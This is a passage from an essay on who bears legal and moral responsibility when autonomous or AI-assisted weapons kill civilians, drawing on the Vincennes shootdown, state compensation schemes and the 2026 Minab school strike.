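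Command responsibility requires a crime by someone else, so it doesn't cover harm from a weapon's unknown error rate, even though its "should have known" standard reaches commanders who were merely careless. A munition has no state of mind and cannot commit a crime, so when it mistakenly attacks a cement truck, the commander has not failed to prevent one. The commander also cannot punish the munition, and the engineers who could correct its software usually work for somebody else.

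Corn gives responsible command as a reason to trust soldiers, but responsible command depends partly on discipline, and the threat of a court martial cannot deter software. Lawmakers could still treat the munition as a subordinate, but that would create a new offence of carelessly supervising a weapon. It would be better to create that offence openly than to stretch a doctrine made for controlling people.

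Command responsibility still applies to the people who launch and monitor the weapon. If drone crews regularly abandon their watch and a battalion keeps launching, a brigade commander who knows this and does nothing may be responsible. But this requires that the battalion's launches be crimes, which depends on whether recklessness is enough.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers and users cannot predict what they will do. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. Programmers who disclosed that a weapon might choose wrong targets can say that whoever sent it into battle accepted the risk. The commander can say that the weapon made the choice and that nobody could have controlled or foreseen it. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow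 concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths such weapons cause, and that using them is therefore wrong.

The usual reply is that the person who authorises the weapon's use remains responsible. Someone who drives a car with unchecked brakes is responsible for the crash, even though they could not have predicted which pedestrian they would hit. The reply is especially strong when the commander has signed for the risk. The weapon's unpredictability may excuse a commander whom the makers misled, but it counts against one who acknowledged it in writing and still launched over a busy road.

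The reply still leaves some gaps. The highway commander may be morally responsible for taking a terrible risk without being guilty of any offence as serious as the deaths. The desert commander may have done everything a careful person could, in which case nobody may deserve blame, as also happens with ordinary weapons. Sparrow's argument is strongest against a weapon so unpredictable that even a careful user could not judge what it might do, but launching such a weapon may be wrong for that very reason.

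Responsibility also becomes harder to assign as more people contribute to a launch. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, note that the UN expert group agreed that humans must retain responsibility. It remained unclear whether one person or several would hold it, and how their contributions would combine. The researchers also conclude that if investigators cannot trace a weapon's effects back to people, nobody can assess who was responsible. The munition's flight records therefore matter for assigning responsibility as well as for engineering.

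### The USS Vincennes inquiry

In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, which became a test of how militaries treat a fatal mistake made with the help of a machine. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when its captain, Will Rogers, ordered the crew to fire on what they took for an attacking F-14 fighter. People identified the aircraft as hostile and decided to fire, so this was not a case of an autonomous weapon choosing its target.

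The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The inquiry attributed the error to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. In Crootof's account, the system labelled the airliner with a fighter's icon, and she blames automation bias for the crew's acceptance of that label despite contradictory evidence, including the aircraft's size. The accounts differ on whether the crew or the system introduced the error, but in both, people failed to check it against better information.

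The inquiry recommended no action against Rogers and only a non-punitive letter of censure for an officer who coordinated air defence. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci dropped the letter. These decisions are consistent with judging people by what they reasonably believed at the time, though they meant nobody was punished for 290 deaths.

The Navy can be much harder on carelessness outside combat. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker, and ten sailors died. Crootof blames a confusing navigation interface, but the ship's captain still pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Some of the difference is fair, since Rogers had only minutes to decide and believed his ship was under attack. A commander who has hours to consider a risk page has less excuse than Rogers did.

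### What the state owes the family

The truck driver's family may care more about getting an explanation and replacing the lost income than about a trial. International law attributes the acts of a country's armed forces to the state, so the family's government does not have to prove which officer was at fault, but it must show that the attack broke an international obligation.

The main objection to relying on state responsibility is that it offers nothing after a genuine accident, since, as Crootof points out, a state that committed no wrongful act is not responsible. A partial reply is that the state's failure to run a test it could have run, or to pass on the results, may itself be a wrongful act. Proving this does not usually require proof of anyone's criminal intent, but it does require a court or commission with the power to hear the claim, and often there is none.

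The Vincennes case shows that victims' families can lose in court and still be compensated through a settlement between governments. Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. An American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because the law protects the government and its suppliers from suits over combat. Iran had also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. Without admitting liability, the United States agreed to pay $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each of the others.

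**Voluntary compensation** of this kind can reach a family without a finding of fault, but the amount depends heavily on politics. After Kunduz, the United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed. Critics object that such payments let a government pay to avoid an investigation. Supporters reply that a family needs money before an investigation ends, and that paying the family does not stop the investigation. This reply is convincing only if the family can accept the money without giving up its claims and the government publishes its findings.

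**Liability without fault** would go further by making payment a duty. Crootof has long argued for ways to compensate civilians harmed by accidents in war, partly to give armed forces a reason to prevent such accidents. Space law offers a precedent in a 1972 treaty, which requires a state that launches a satellite to pay for damage the satellite does on the ground, however careful the launch was. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris there in 1978.

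The strongest objection is that states would have to pay for lawful attacks. But compensation is not a punishment, and it places the cost of not knowing a weapon's risks on the government that decided how much testing to do, instead of on the driver's family. A rule that covered only autonomous weapons might also push commanders towards unguided artillery that kills more people, so the rule should cover accidental civilian deaths from any weapon.

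Whether that changes the government's behaviour depends on the amount. Suppose a $6 million test series would find and fix a flaw that otherwise causes wrong attacks in 1% of 2,000 launches, with two deaths each time:

2,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 40 deaths

At $300,000 per death, the government would owe $12 million, so the tests would pay for themselves. At $6,000, it would owe $240,000, and skipping the tests would be much cheaper. A government should not need a financial reason to prevent 40 deaths, but having one might help a programme office defend its test budget.

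Compensation also faces serious practical problems. Someone must verify deaths behind enemy lines, and few governments will agree during a war to pay claims that enemy officials have certified. A neutral claims commission could help, but states would still have to accept its authority.

### What is known about Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The strike is not an established case of an autonomous weapon choosing its target. The Pentagon used the Maven Smart System in the campaign, but *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven as a program that combines data and supports decisions. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military leaders said the compound would have been a deliberate target,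 which people select in advance.

Several basic facts remain disputed or unpublished:

- **The number of dead.** O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156, including 120 children. KEYT, an American television station, cites Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults.
- **Who fired.** American officials have told reporters that a military investigation found the United States responsible. But in June President Trump said "I don't think it was us", according to Sky News' *Senators demand Pentagon reveals outcome of Minab school strike probe* (2026).
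- **What part AI played.** In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. Later reports, which O'Connor summarises, cite over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings.
- **What the Pentagon concluded.** It had not published its findings by November 26.

The accounts of AI's role may be compatible. Analysts could have mislabelled the school years earlier, and others could have relied on software to catch the mistake. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. If so, people may have thought each check less necessary because they assumed there was another.

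At Minab, as in the munition's case, someone apparently had the missing knowledge. Albergotti reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked why an analyst's concerns were ignored and why the school stayed on the target list for years.

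If those reports are right, criminal liability depends on whom the warnings reached. An officer may have been reckless if they approved the strike after reading that the intelligence was out of date. An officer who never saw the warning may have been blameless, and whoever set it aside may not have known which target it concerned. KEYT quotes an official as saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers. A prosecutor could find that many people contributed to the deaths but none had the state of mind required for a war crime.

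A state can be responsible even if no single officer is guilty. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a war-crimes investigation a week after the strike. When the preliminary findings emerged, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The argument is strong if the warnings existed and there was time to act on them. There is much more time to check a target chosen long in advance than an airliner approaching a ship. A UN fact-finding mission is also investigating, and one of its members said its work was at an early stage, according to Middle East Eye.

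Some of the relevant decisions were about offices and budgets. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had not fully implemented any of the objectives in its 2022 civilian-harm plan by the end of fiscal 2025. A full staff might still have missed the school, but officials who weaken a safeguard should have to explain that decision when the kind of accident it was meant to prevent occurs.

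### What the signature does

The commander's signed page can help either side in court. Where the law requires virtual certainty, an entry saying nobody knew the error rate is close to a defence. Where recklessness is enough, the same entry proves the commander knew of the danger, which is often the hardest thing for a prosecutor to show. The defence then depends on the rest of the page. The desert commander can point to the empty box, the drone watch, the rejected alternatives and the threat to the base, while the highway commander has little to point to. A signature therefore tends to protect careful commanders and expose careless ones, provided the reasons on the page are true and the signer had time to consider them.

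When software produces targets quickly, reviewers may not have time to judge each one. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If someone reviewed a target for only ten seconds, their name beside it identifies a person to blame but is poor evidence that they made a judgement.

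The signature can also draw attention away from people who never signed. Suppose a programme manager cancelled the cement-truck trials two years earlier to save money, knowing why the testers wanted them. Investigators will probably still start with the commander, because the commander signed and the manager did not choose the mission. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who, like this commander, absorbs the blame for a system over which they had limited control. Developers can also benefit when blame falls on the person who made the decision. Amnesty International USA accused Anthropic's chief executive of shifting blame for Minab to an unnamed human decision-maker, though he had also said he did not know whether or how the company's software was used.

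A commander should be able to accept only the risks that others have disclosed. The page should therefore name whoever decided not to run each missing test, with the date and the reason, and record whether the commander asked for the results. American law already applies a similar rule to contractors. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a company that built equipment to government specifications can avoid liability for a design defect only if it warned the government of dangers that the company knew about and the government did not. Officials who withhold test results should likewise remain responsible even if someone else signed.

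The June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, does not settle how to divide the blame. The Council on Foreign Relations reads it as placing accountability for AI use in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The White House's text is narrower and makes commanders, directors and agency heads accountable for "these obligations", which concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, and Americans' privacy and civil liberties. The clause does not mention mistaken strikes or foreign civilians. Commanders remain answerable for such harm under military law, and nothing in the memorandum excuses the officials who cancelled the tests. The driver's family could not use the memorandum against any of them, because it creates no rights enforceable in court.
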